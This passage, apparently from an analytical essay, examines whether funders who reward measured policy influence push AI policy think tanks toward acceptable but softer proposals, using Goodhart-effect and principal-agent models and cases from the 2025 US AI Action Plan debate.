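| Export controls on chips | Championed location verification | Proposed stronger controls | Advocated location verification |
| Research priorities | Saw its recommendations reflected | Proposed research on interpretability and control | Recommended opening federal scientific data for AI training |
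| Oversight of the most capable models | Welcomed a larger role for the government's AI testing centre | Proposed testing for national security risks | Had long recommended monitoring the leading companies |
| Incidents and threats | Had called for a government warning system | Proposed a federal capacity to respond | Welcomed a new centre for sharing information |

Several organisations claimed a connection to the same provisions, most clearly for location verification. Their claims can all be true, because most of them describe only a resemblance. FAI's author wrote that parts of the plan were "in line with" or "parallel" to earlier recommendations, and MacKenzie wrote only that it included proposals ARI had shared. But a funder that supported all three groups and counted adopted recommendations would count some provisions two or three times.

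Some resemblance between the plan and the submissions was almost inevitable. According to the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, the White House published 10,068 comments from the public consultation. Institute for Progress' *AI Action Plan Database* (2025) sorts more than 4,700 recommendations from them. The final plan had 103 recommendations, so the database contains more than 45 for each one. The Open Source Initiative had asked the government to encourage open-source AI, and FAI's author also linked the plan's support for open models to earlier advice. An organisation that submitted a dozen sensible ideas could expect to find a few of them in the plan even if no official had read its submission.

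IAPS has a better case than most for claiming influence on location verification. Soon after the plan came out, one of its researchers wrote that he and a colleague had published the first full report on the idea the year before. An unusual proposal with a clear starting date is easier to trace than a general call for more research. But this doesn't show that officials got the idea from IAPS, or that they wouldn't have found it elsewhere. IAPS also acknowledged that the plan only called for the government to explore the idea.

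Counting adoptions also leaves out defeats. The plan told federal agencies to limit AI funding for states whose AI regulations the administration considered too burdensome. ARI had campaigned against measures like this, and MacKenzie said so in the same announcement, but a count of adopted proposals would include only ARI's seven successes. If the funding rule did more harm than the seven proposals did good by ARI's own standards, ARI would still get a high score for the plan.

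An organisation that reported an adopted recommendation in July 2025 was reporting a government promise to act. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that most of the plan's 103 recommendations had seen some progress, but that delivery in infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports was still under way. Counts of these promises vary, and Curl, who sorted the plan's contents by agency, counted between about 125 and 150 policy actions.

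### What think tanks know about their own influence

An organisation knows more about its own meetings and contacts than any funder does, so it might have better measures of its influence. In 2022, Bressan and Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, looked for such measures. For *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (2023), they interviewed 19 people from 16 think tanks, ranging from the Brookings Institution in Washington to smaller groups in Serbia, Lebanon and South Korea. None of the interviewees claimed to have a system they found useful in every respect, and most doubted the value of at least some of the figures their organisations collected.

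Bressan and Hoxtell also compiled more than 60 indicators that think tanks use. Only a few measure changes in policy, such as whether a government adopted an idea or whether a think tank's wording appeared in a law. Far more measure the organisation's own activity or visibility, including newsletter subscribers, languages of publication and the number of countries staff have visited. The interviewees partly blamed funders, whose reporting requirements often favour things that are easy to count.

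Some think tanks also try to record the effects of their work. One that works on ending violent conflicts keeps a database in which staff rate whether each publication or meeting gave decision-makers new knowledge, changed their attitudes or changed their behaviour. These are much better questions than how many meetings took place, but the staff are rating their own work, and the organisation admits that the ratings are subjective. Bressan and Hoxtell thought the most direct evidence was an official telling a think tank that its research had helped to shape a decision.

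Many think tanks say they influence policy, despite the lack of good measures. *Think Tanks and Impact* (2025), by On Think Tanks, reports that 77 percent of participating think tanks in a 2024 survey said they had directly influenced specific policy outcomes in the previous five years. Larger think tanks were no more likely to say so than smaller ones. The survey had no question about how they knew, which On Think Tanks calls a lesson for the next edition.

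The 77 percent figure measures how many think tanks believe they had influence, or want others to believe it. It may not be far from the share that did, since one success in five years was enough for a yes, and a think tank can have good evidence about a single law without having a system that works for everything it does. But the figure would be much the same if many respondents were taking credit for decisions that governments would have made anyway.

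Well-placed insiders may be better able to judge an organisation's influence. On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* (2025) is by an evaluator who had argued for years that attribution was "a mirage". He partly changed his mind after a review of the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research, a body at the World Health Organization. Ministers, senior researchers and others named specific health policies that they thought would have been weaker without the Alliance. People who took part in a decision often know what changed their minds. However, some had probably benefited from the Alliance's grants and contacts, which gave them a reason to be generous. They can also be sincerely mistaken about what would have happened otherwise.

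### Influence that leaves no record

Even the officials who made a decision sometimes can't say where the idea came from. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, described this in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). The paper distinguishes seven meanings of "using" research. People usually think of the one in which an official has a problem, a study supplies the missing facts and the official acts on them. Weiss thought this was rare. She thought research more often influenced policy through "enlightenment", in which general ideas spread slowly through journalism, conversation and professional training until they change what officials see as a problem or consider possible.

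An official may take it for granted that companies should test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, without having read any of the papers that argued for it. Those papers would have had a large effect, but no citation, meeting or matching recommendation would record it. Weiss did not think such influence was always good. Weak or oversimplified findings can spread in the same way, and they go unchecked because nobody remembers where they came from.

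Slow influence is especially hard to measure when the government of the day is hostile to an idea. On Think Tanks gives the example of Chile, where think tanks kept democratic ideas alive under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship and inspired the elected government that took power in the 1990s. A funder who checked in 1980 for government citations, invitations to brief ministers or adopted recommendations would presumably have found almost none.

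## Why would rewarding influence favour acceptable proposals?

Officials are more likely to take up proposals they already like, so measured influence depends on a proposal's acceptability as well as the quality of its analysis. A funder who rewards influence therefore rewards both. Economists and statisticians have studied several ways this could change which organisations survive, what their researchers work on and what they tell officials. Most of these changes could happen without anyone being dishonest.

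### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by what weakens the link between the proxy and the goal.

A *regressional* effect arises because the proxy is inexact. If a funder picks the most cited of 50 think tanks, the winner is probably good at research, but it has probably also been lucky, perhaps because a scandal broke the week its report came out. Its research is therefore likely to be less exceptional than its citation count. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental kind of effect because it happens with every imperfect measure.

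An *extremal* effect occurs when a proxy works in the normal range but fails outside it. Think tanks that brief officials 20 times a year may do better research than those that brief them five times, because officials go back to people who were useful. But a think tank that gives 300 briefings a year may have little time left for research.

In a *causal* effect, the funder's intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. Suppose a funder notices that officials tend to cite good reports, and pays for a press officer at every think tank it supports. Citations go up, but the reports are no better.

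An *adversarial* effect comes from people with goals of their own. A think tank that needs one of its recommendations adopted could find out what a ministry is about to announce and recommend it the week before. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

Luck and acceptability can both make influence a poor guide to quality, but acceptability is the harder problem for a funder. Luck varies from year to year, so a funder can reduce its effect by looking at a longer record. An organisation that always tells ministers what they want to hear will look influential in every year of that record. Favouring such organisations also pushes the advice towards what ministers already want, whereas favouring lucky ones needn't push it in any particular direction.

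### Choosing organisations by their influence

Suppose that a funder chooses among organisations and that none of them changes its work in response. Let each organisation's measured influence be

M = Q + P,

where Q is the quality of its analysis and P is the acceptability of its proposals. Both have an average of zero, so a positive Q means better than average, and they are jointly normal, which means that they follow the usual bell curve together. The funder sees M and wants to know Q.

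With normal distributions, the best estimate of Q is a straight-line function of M. The slope of the line is the covariance of Q and M divided by the variance of M. Writing cov for the covariance between quality and acceptability, these are

cov(Q, M) = cov(Q, Q + P) = var Q + cov, and

var M = var(Q + P) = var Q + var P + 2cov.

The expected quality of an organisation with influence m is therefore

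E[Q | M = m] = m × (var Q + cov) / (var Q + var P + 2cov).

If quality and acceptability are independent, cov is zero. If acceptability also has three times the variance of quality, the fraction is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter. When an organisation is 8 points above average in influence, the funder should then expect 2 of those points to come from quality and 6 from acceptability.

Choosing by influence is still better than choosing at random here. The top tenth of organisations by influence would be about 0.9 standard deviations above average in quality. If the funder could see quality directly and chose the top tenth on that basis, the figure would be about 1.75. So the funder gets about half the possible improvement in quality, but also selects much more strongly for agreeable proposals.

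The result changes if good analysis tends to be either more welcome or less welcome than bad analysis. The table shows the result for different correlations between quality and welcomeness, with the same variances as before.

| Correlation between quality and acceptability | Share of a lead in influence that comes from quality |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 30% |
| 0 | 25% |
| −0.3 | 16% |
| −0.58 | 0% |
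| −0.75 | −21% |

Choosing by influence picks worse-than-average analysis only when the share is negative, which happens when cov is below −var Q. For that, the correlation must be below minus the standard deviation of quality divided by the standard deviation of acceptability, which is about −0.58 in this example. If quality varies more than acceptability, no correlation is low enough, because correlations can't go below −1.

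*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a closely related formula for everything that scores above a high threshold on the proxy. It assumes that the goal varies more than the gap between goal and proxy, so a reversal can't happen in its version.

A correlation of −0.58 would be very strong, and would require officials to dislike good analysis quite consistently. That might be true on a narrow question where the correct answer embarrasses everyone involved, but it seems unlikely for AI policy as a whole. It is therefore more defensible to say that funding by influence selects weakly for good research and strongly for welcome conclusions. It probably does not select for bad research.

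Influence is also a poor guide to which leading organisation does the best research. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the correlation between the proxy and the goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises. In the independent case above, the correlation between influence and quality is 0.5 across all organisations but only about 0.23 within the top tenth by influence. A funder who knows which think tank is the most influential in Washington and which is the fourth learns very little about the quality of their research.

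These results depend on bell curves, which rarely produce extreme values. Real access may be much more uneven. A think tank that employs the president's former chief of staff might have 50 times as many meetings as a typical one. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are common, pushing the measure ever higher can become useless for the goal, or even harmful.

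Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case in which the gaps between the proxy and the goal are sometimes enormous and tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. Stricter selection by the proxy then pushes the average value of the goal closer to its minimum. If AI policy worked this way, the most influential organisation would probably have extraordinary access and terrible analysis, but nobody knows whether access and quality are related like this.

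The effects of selection can also accumulate, because new organisations copy successful ones and hire people who trained there. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) summarises a model by Smaldino and McElreath of how this could happen in science. In the model, laboratories that publish more pass on their methods to more successors. Less rigorous methods produce more papers, so those methods become dominant even though no scientist deliberately lowers their standards.

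Braganza thought the model made an important omission, because scientists also care about doing good science. When he simulated competitors with some inner motivation to serve the real goal, that motivation could limit how far they drifted towards chasing the proxy.

He also points out that a proxy can correlate closely with the goal today and still be easy to corrupt, because the correlation reflects only what competitors do now. If there is an easier way to raise the proxy that contributes less to the goal, somebody may find it once the rewards are large enough. A study showing that influential think tanks currently do good research would therefore be reassuring about today's funding, but much less so about a plan to pay them according to their influence.

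### Dividing effort between influence and correctness

Organisations can also respond to rewards by changing how they spend their time. The standard economic account, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), begins with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests didn't measure. Both could be right, because a reward affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

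A policy researcher faces a similar choice. She can spend effort e1 on influence, for example by meeting officials and writing summaries for them, and effort e2 on correctness, for example by checking data and looking for objections to her own conclusions. Suppose the total cost to her is

(e1² + e2²)/2 + g·e1·e2.

The number g measures how much harder each kind of work becomes when she does more of the other, and it is positive if the two compete for the same time and energy. The formula comes from *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016), a later paper on bonuses in banking and other competitive professions.

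The funder pays a reward b for each unit of effort on influence. It can't observe correctness, so it pays nothing for that, but the researcher has some inner motivation v to get things right. She chooses e1 and e2 to make this as large as possible:

b·e1 + v·e2 − (e1² + e2²)/2 − g·e1·e2.

At the best choice, a little more of either kind of effort costs exactly what it brings in. This gives two equations, b = e1 + g·e2 and v = e2 + g·e1, and solving them gives

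e1 = (b − g·v)/(1 − g²) and

e2 = (v − g·b)/(1 − g²).

The reward for influence appears in the formula for correctness with a minus sign. The table shows the results for g = 0.5 and v = 1.

| Reward for influence (b) | Effort on influence (e1) | Effort on correctness (e2) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

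Raising the reward from 1 to 1.5 doubles the researcher's effort on influence and halves her effort on correctness. Her total effort also rises, so a funder would see a busier researcher with more meetings to report. She still cares as much about being right, but each hour she spends checking her work now means giving up more reward.

Rewarding influence has no effect on correctness if g is zero, and it improves the research if g is negative, because the two kinds of work then help each other. With g = −0.5, raising the reward for influence from 1 to 1.5 increases effort on correctness from 2 to 2.33. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise conclude that paying for test scores makes more sense if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones.

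For policy research, g is probably positive when a deadline is close, because a researcher with a week left before a hearing has to choose between another interview with an engineer and another meeting with a senator's staff. Over a whole career, g may well be negative, because a researcher who has never met any officials is likely to misunderstand what officials can do.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be best to pay a fixed sum even when one of the tasks is easy to measure. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder to remodel a house and can see whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the builder will do some work without a bonus and can move effort freely between speed and care, and that a careless job is worthless to the owner. Any bonus for speed would then draw all the builder's effort into speed. The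 owner does better to pay a flat fee and ask for a sensible balance, which in grantmaking would mean something like core funding.

More generally, in their model, the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it. Few things a funder pays for are harder to measure than whether advice about dangers that may be years away is correct.

### Telling people what they already think

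In the multitask model, a researcher with too little time makes more mistakes, but there is no reason for them to lean in any particular direction. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why they might lean towards the opinions of whoever is judging the work.

*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, describes the model. A boss needs to estimate a number and asks an employee to investigate. The harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so the boss can check his work only by comparing his estimate with her own rough one, and she pays him more when the two are close. This encourages him to investigate, because both estimates are related to the truth, but it also encourages him to find out what she thinks and move his answer towards it.

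Suppose an official believes there is a 10 percent chance that a planned safety test for AI models would miss a dangerous ability, while a researcher's evidence points to 40 percent. If the researcher knows the official's opinion and wants her to find his work credible, he might report 20 percent. The official then gets a number that is too low, and she may take it as independent support for her view even though her view partly determined it.

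Prendergast's argument applies to subjective evaluation, which most AI policy funders seem to use to judge their grantees. A funder who relied entirely on the judgement of experienced staff instead of citation counts could still get yes-men, because the staff would have to judge advice partly by whether it fitted what they already believed. Prendergast shows that firms may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep their workers honest.

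Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute how general this is. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they argue that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and honest reports from the same employee, so funders don't always have to choose between the two. Their argument applies less to grants that depend on someone's general impression of an organisation, because these involve no carefully designed contract.

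The blog Overcoming Bias objects that in Prendergast's model, a sensible boss would hide her opinion until the employee had reported, but real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. It suggests that this is because bosses have bosses too, and look foolish if their own subordinates disagree with them. This seems relevant to governments, where ministers announce their views in speeches and strategies, so an AI policy organisation can usually learn a ministry's position easily.

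Researchers can also gain by disagreeing. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue that when only the employee knows how good his information is, he may defy his boss to look able. Similarly, a think tank that contradicts a popular minister might gain a reputation for expertise with funders who admire independence. That incentive would offset some of the pressure to conform, although a researcher who disagrees to look clever isn't reporting accurately either.

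An adviser can distort advice even when they want almost the same thing as the official. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows this with a numerical example, adapted here to a minister. She can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or leave things as they are, which is worth 5.2 to her. Policy A is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and policy B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. The minister knows these odds, but only the adviser knows the actual values. The adviser values each policy as she does but gets nothing if she adopts neither, rather like an organisation whose funder counts adoptions.

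Suppose the adviser always recommended the better policy. The minister would accept A, because the adviser would recommend it only when it was worth 7. She would reject B, because the adviser would recommend it whenever A was worth 1, and B would then be worth only 5 on average, less than 5.2.

The adviser therefore has a reason to distort his advice. When A is worth 1 and B is worth 4, he recommends A one time in three, even though he and the minister would both prefer B. Because he withholds some of the weaker recommendations of B, its average value rises to 5.2 when he does recommend it. The minister is then only just willing to consider B and accepts one in four recommendations of it, while she accepts every recommendation of A.

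Che and colleagues call this pandering. The adviser leans towards the policy that is easier to accept on his word, which here is A, even though A is worth 4 on average and B is worth 5. The pandering also does some good, because if the adviser were completely honest about which policy was better, the minister would never accept B, even when it was worth 6. If leaving things as they are were worth more than 5.5 to her, she wouldn't accept either policy on his recommendation.

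### Choosing which questions to study

An organisation can also favour acceptable proposals by choosing different topics, without changing any of its findings. Suppose a team has 100 working days. It can write ten modest proposals, such as small improvements to a reporting form, or two proposals that officials won't want to hear, such as a power to halt the training of dangerous models.

| | Ten modest proposals | Two unwelcome proposals |
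|---|---|---|
| Days for each | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that the government adopts each one | 50% | 4% |
| Value of each adopted proposal | 1 | 100 |
| Expected adoptions | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 |
| Expected value | 5 × 1 = 5 | 0.08 × 100 = 8 |
| Chance of no adoptions at all | 0.1% | 92% |

The unwelcome proposals are worth 60 percent more, but the modest ones produce over 60 times as many adoptions. Pursuing the unwelcome proposals would be very risky for a team that needs something to show at its next renewal, because it would have nothing to report 92 percent of the time.

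This distortion is hard to detect because the loss is two reports that nobody wrote. A reviewer who checked all ten modest proposals could find each one correct, useful and well written.

The example assumes that the unwelcome proposals are right, however, and officials may have rejected them for good reasons. Suppose each has a probability p of being right, in which case adopting it is worth 100, and otherwise adopting it does 100 units of damage. The expected value of the two proposals is then

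0.08 × (100p − 100(1 − p)) = 16p − 8.

The unwelcome proposals have a higher expected value than the modest ones, which are worth 5, only if the team is more than about 81 percent sure of them. At 70 percent, their expected value is 3.2, and the team would do better to write the modest ones. If a mistaken proposal were useless but harmless, the team would have to be about 63 percent sure. The modest proposals may be mistaken too, but an error in a reporting form does less damage than an error in a law that shuts down a company's main project.

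The comparison is also sensitive to the chance of adoption, which no funder can observe. If that chance were 2.5 percent instead of 4 percent, the two options would have equal value even with no risk of error. So an organisation can't justify bold work just by saying it would be enormously valuable if it succeeded. It needs good reasons to believe its analysis and some idea of how a government might adopt its proposal.

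### The objection that unadopted advice helps nobody

A funder might reply that acceptability ought to count, because a proposal that no government will ever adopt prevents no accidents.

There is a good case for some reward for influence. In the topic example, all the value of the unwelcome proposals came from the 4 percent chance that a government would adopt them. The multitask model also supports some reward for influence if advice has to be both heard and correct. Suppose the value of the researcher's work is her effort to be right multiplied by her effort to be heard, so that it is worthless if she neglects either. With the same figures as before, the value is 0 when the reward is 0.5, because she makes no effort to be heard. It rises to a maximum of 0.5 when the reward is 1.25, and falls back to 0 when the reward is 2, because she makes no effort to be right. On these assumptions,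 a funder should pay for influence, but only moderately.

The objection doesn't justify counting adoptions, though, because the expected value of 8 already allows for the 96 percent chance that a government ignores each proposal. A count is a poor measure because it gives the same credit for a better form as for a law that prevents a disaster.

Acceptability can also change quickly. The 4 percent chance of adoption might be an average of a 2 percent chance in normal times and a 22 percent chance after a serious AI accident, if an accident has a 10 percent chance of happening:

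0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%.

More than half of the expected value would then come from the one case in ten in which an accident happens and officials suddenly want a serious plan, which must have been written beforehand. In the other nine, the funder would see an organisation that had spent half its year on a proposal almost nobody wanted.

Some advice is useful even if it never leads to an adopted recommendation. An analysis may persuade a minister to drop a harmful plan, or show a regulator that a test it relies on doesn't work. It may also make a proposal more acceptable over time, through the slow influence that Weiss described. Organisations that worked only on proposals that were already acceptable would leave this work to others.

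The pandering model offers a better defence of compromise. Officials may stop listening to an organisation that never softens anything, and they may listen to its major proposal if it softens a minor one. That defence works only if the organisation eventually uses its access to say something unwelcome. If its funder counts meetings and adoptions, the organisation will always have a reason to put that off.

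### When the effect should be weak

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that using an imperfect proxy always creates some pressure to make it a worse proxy, but that it fails only under certain conditions, and often only partially. In AI policy, the pressure should be weakest where at least some of the following are true.

Rewarding influence would distort research less if good proposals also tended to be acceptable to officials. If the correlation between quality and acceptability in the selection example were 0.6 instead of 0, the correlation between influence and quality would rise from 0.5 to about 0.83. A funder could then choose by influence and seldom make a serious mistake. Such a correlation is most plausible for technical questions on which officials have no settled position and would suffer from an error, such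 as how to word a definition so that it covers the right AI models. It is least plausible when the correct answer would slow down an industry that the government is trying to promote.

**Researchers have strong professional norms.** In the multitask model, suppose the inner motivation v is 2 instead of 1. Raising the reward for influence from 1 to 1.5 then reduces effort on correctness from 2 to 1.67, a fall of a sixth instead of a half. The absolute fall is the same, but far more careful work remains. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2019) presents an earlier version of Braganza's model with a similar result. Competitors settle at a level of corruption that depends on how much information the proxy contains and how strongly they care about the real goal. But norms of accuracy do little to influence the choice of topics, because a scrupulous team can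 get every proposal right while writing only modest ones.

**Organisations have several funders who judge differently.** Suppose an organisation gets half its money from a funder whose reward for influence is 2 and half from one who ignores influence. If the rewards average out, the organisation faces a reward of 1, and its effort on correctness is 0.67 instead of zero. This helps only if the funders judge independently. Five funders who consult the same people in Washington may put as much pressure on an organisation as a single funder.

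Having more funders could even strengthen the rewards for influence. Bénabou and Tirole study employers who compete for talented staff but can't tell who is talented. High bonuses appeal most to people who expect to earn them, so employers raise bonuses to attract the best, and effort shifts away from tasks that nobody measures. In their model, some competition between employers is better than a monopoly, but too much makes things worse. Grants differ from bonuses, and foundations don't usually try to outbid each other, but new donors could have a similar effect if they all wanted to support the most visibly influential organisations.

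In the multitask example, the researcher still puts all her effort into correctness when the reward is small, at 0.5. Braganza gives the general conclusion of such models as "poorer performance measures should be met with weaker incentive contracts". A funder who treats influence as a minor consideration should therefore do much less harm than one who ranks organisations by it.

Even if a funder gives influence a small weight, the reward for it can be large. If two organisations are similar in every other respect, a few extra citations may decide which gets the grant, and the loser may have to close. In Braganza's simulation, competitors that score too low on the proxy to survive have an especially strong incentive to raise their score. An organisation with six months of money left has much more reason to please officials than one with three years of money, even if the same funder judges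 both by the same criteria.

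## Have AI policy organisations softened their proposals to gain influence?

Some people in AI policy admit that they ask for less than they think is needed because they don't expect to get more. One campaign group says it began with more conventional campaigns to attract its first funding. But nobody appears to have shown that an organisation changed its recommendations because a funder rewarded measured influence.

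Showing that an organisation softened its proposals requires knowing what it wanted to say as well as what it said. The best evidence would be documents, such as a blunt draft, a milder published version and an email explaining the difference. Testimony from people who were involved is less reliable, because they may misremember or hold a grudge. Inference is weaker still, because an outsider can only guess why a report is mild. The public evidence in AI policy is almost all testimony and inference.

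### The Center for AI Policy's message

In April 2025, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy talked to a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which had declined to fund the Center a year earlier. The manager's main objection was that the Center seemed to be publicly mixing up the problem of AI that is unreliable or runs critical systems with the problem of AI that deceives people and kills everyone. He worried that the Center had given up, or would give up, clarity and honesty to gain political influence.

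Green-Lowe told the manager that the Center firmly opposed any such trade, and cited three recent articles in which it had openly stated its fear of human extinction. By Green-Lowe's account, the manager didn't directly respond. Green-Lowe also defends mentioning lesser risks to congressional staff. The articles show that the Center was still warning publicly about extinction, but they can't show what its staff emphasised in private meetings.

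Five months earlier, a donor had come to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the Center was unusually frank. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), a long post reviewing AI policy groups, praises the Center for pushing its case openly instead of saving up influence for later. The post calls the Center's model law "a breath of fresh air". The law would have made buyers of advanced AI chips register, required permits for the most advanced systems, and let the government shut down a system that was going rogue. The donor and the observer who suspected the Center of selling out both cared about extinction, and both were looking at public material.

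The fund manager also held the suspected softening against the Center. A group that wanted his approval would have had a reason to be blunter, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Not all funders, then, push groups to soften their proposals.

### Do think tanks avoid talking about extinction?

The broadest accusation comes from Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of ControlAI, a group that wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In his early 2026 essay *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, he complains that many think tanks almost never tell policymakers plainly about the risk of extinction. He blames, among other things, the fear of seeming extreme, close ties to AI companies and a community that rewards overly clever plans.

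According to Alfour, many experts warned ControlAI that it could not raise extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation with politicians, and some recommended "current issues" instead. They thought these subjects were outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. He doesn't name the experts or the think tanks, and he doesn't compare any documents. His account is good evidence that he received such advice, but weaker evidence of why other organisations write what they do.

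Alfour says more about his own side. ControlAI started with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise". Separate campaigns covered the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings). They mentioned extinction along with many other things. ControlAI raised enough money for a long campaign about superintelligence only after these short ones. Alfour says that while he was fundraising, people often asked why ControlAI didn't take on a less problematic project.

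This is probably the best public evidence that the need for money has shaped an AI policy group's message. Alfour was in a position to know, and the admission doesn't flatter ControlAI. But he describes pressure from donors' preferences, and doesn't mention anyone counting citations or adopted recommendations. A commenter on the essay thought the deepfake campaign was misleading and suspected that ControlAI's real motive was to slow down AI. Alfour denied misleading anyone and pointed to the longer report behind the campaign.

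Outsiders disagree about whether funded groups play down the risk of extinction from AI or exaggerate it. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* accuses Open Philanthropy of preferring groups that seem respectable and downplay the risk. Its author spent only an hour or two on each organisation and warned that some of the judgements could be substantially wrong. An older Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, made almost the opposite complaint. It described more than a dozen fellows working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks on salaries funded by Open Philanthropy, and a wider network pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda.

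Both complaints could be partly true, since different grantees may say different things to different people. The critics also judge proposals differently. Someone who wants to halt AI development will find a think tank's paper on testing standards timid, while someone who worries mainly about discrimination by AI systems may think the same paper deals with far-fetched risks.

A mild proposal is also not necessarily a softened one. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* criticises a Centre for Long-Term Resilience report on risk management at AI companies, which recommended that specialist risk advisers challenge a company's plans but not make the final decisions. The donor thought the advisers should be able to veto the release of a dangerous model. Companies would plainly be more comfortable with the Centre's version, but without an earlier draft that included a veto, there is no reason to assume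 that the Centre ever wanted one.

### Other reasons for a mild message

Researchers may leave out extinction because they think it is unlikely or because it isn't their subject. A specialist in chip smuggling doesn't need a view on whether superintelligence would kill everyone. But researchers who think extinction is likely and hide this from officials are withholding something that matters to the officials' decisions, whatever their reason. Alfour regards this as dishonest even when it works.

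American tax limits on lobbying are another possible explanation, but only for some omissions. They may well lead a think tank that is an ordinary charity to avoid asking Congress for a ban, but they don't stop it from publishing research that says AI could cause human extinction.

Donors also have preferences that have little to do with influence. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts from his time at the Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe describes good policy ideas as "orphaned" because nobody has worked them out in detail or argued for them in politics. He blames this on the funders' research backgrounds. If he is right, the field has few bold legislative proposals partly because its funders care too little about political influence.

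### Asking for what seems possible

People who work on AI policy often explain a modest proposal by saying that a stronger one would fail. One example is the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises stricter safeguards as its models become more capable. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* paraphrases the leading advocates of these policies as thinking that a complete pause would be better but isn't feasible, so a scaling policy is a reasonable compromise. If this second-hand account is fair, these advocates openly chose what to ask for based on what others would accept.

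Whether an organisation tells officials that it has softened a proposal makes a large difference. Officials who hear only the modest proposal may reasonably conclude that the experts think it is enough. They would know it may be too weak if the organisation told them, "We would prefer a pause, but this is the most you are likely to accept."

Supporters of modest steps argue that AI companies are richer and more powerful than safety groups, which would probably lose an open fight with them. They also argue that careful rules take time to write, that crude ones could do a lot of economic damage, and that small measures can be useful in their own right. As an example of a useful small measure, Alfour's critics pointed to the testing of AI models. One of them searched for what five of ControlAI's parliamentary supporters had said about AI, and found only one speech on superintelligence, by the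 MP Ben Lake. Lake relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for worrying behaviour. Alfour had dismissed such testing as a distraction, but it provided some of the best material for his own campaign.

The case for a radical demand depends partly on how much time there is. If dangerous systems are two years away, a ten-year plan to build trust with officials is useless. Critics of modest steps also doubt that people who gain influence by being agreeable will ever use it to push for stronger measures. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* cites James C. Thomson's 1968 article on the Vietnam War, which described officials who kept putting off their dissent until they were in a stronger position, and so never dissented. The post argues that the same thing happens in AI policy, but the evidence is a handful of anecdotes.

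The right message may also depend on the audience. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI with winning over more than a hundred parliamentarians by talking about extinction, but argues that public campaigns should start with whatever people already care about. The essay also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Fear of distracting the public from today's problems is therefore a poor reason to avoid the subject, although campaigners may have other reasons to start with another topic.

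These disagreements would exist even if grants were unconditional. A sensible person who wanted only to reduce risk, and who had never met a funder, might still choose a modest proposal because it was more likely to be adopted, so it is very hard to detect the effect of funding just by reading proposals.

### Did the message change after January 2025?

The change of US administration in January 2025 offers a way to test whether AI policy organisations adapt their proposals to gain influence. The new government disliked AI regulation and cared a lot about competition with China, so organisations that follow political demand should have started to ask for less regulation or to present their old ideas as ways to beat China. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of organisations' proposals before and after the change.

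The available examples are mixed. Several groups advertised how much they agreed with the AI Action Plan, but IAPS's work on location verification began before the new administration took office, and Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the plan but also criticised part of it. Organisations may well have changed which of their ideas they advertised, which is a smaller change than abandoning the unwelcome ones.

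Coalitions also affect how proposals are worded. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a declaration of AI policy priorities promoted by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit. The declaration's supporters ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and included labour unions and a conservative think tank. The priorities had titles such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". The newspaper noted that these allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. A declaration has to suit everyone who signs it, so the mild titles are weak evidence about whether the institute had changed its own demands.

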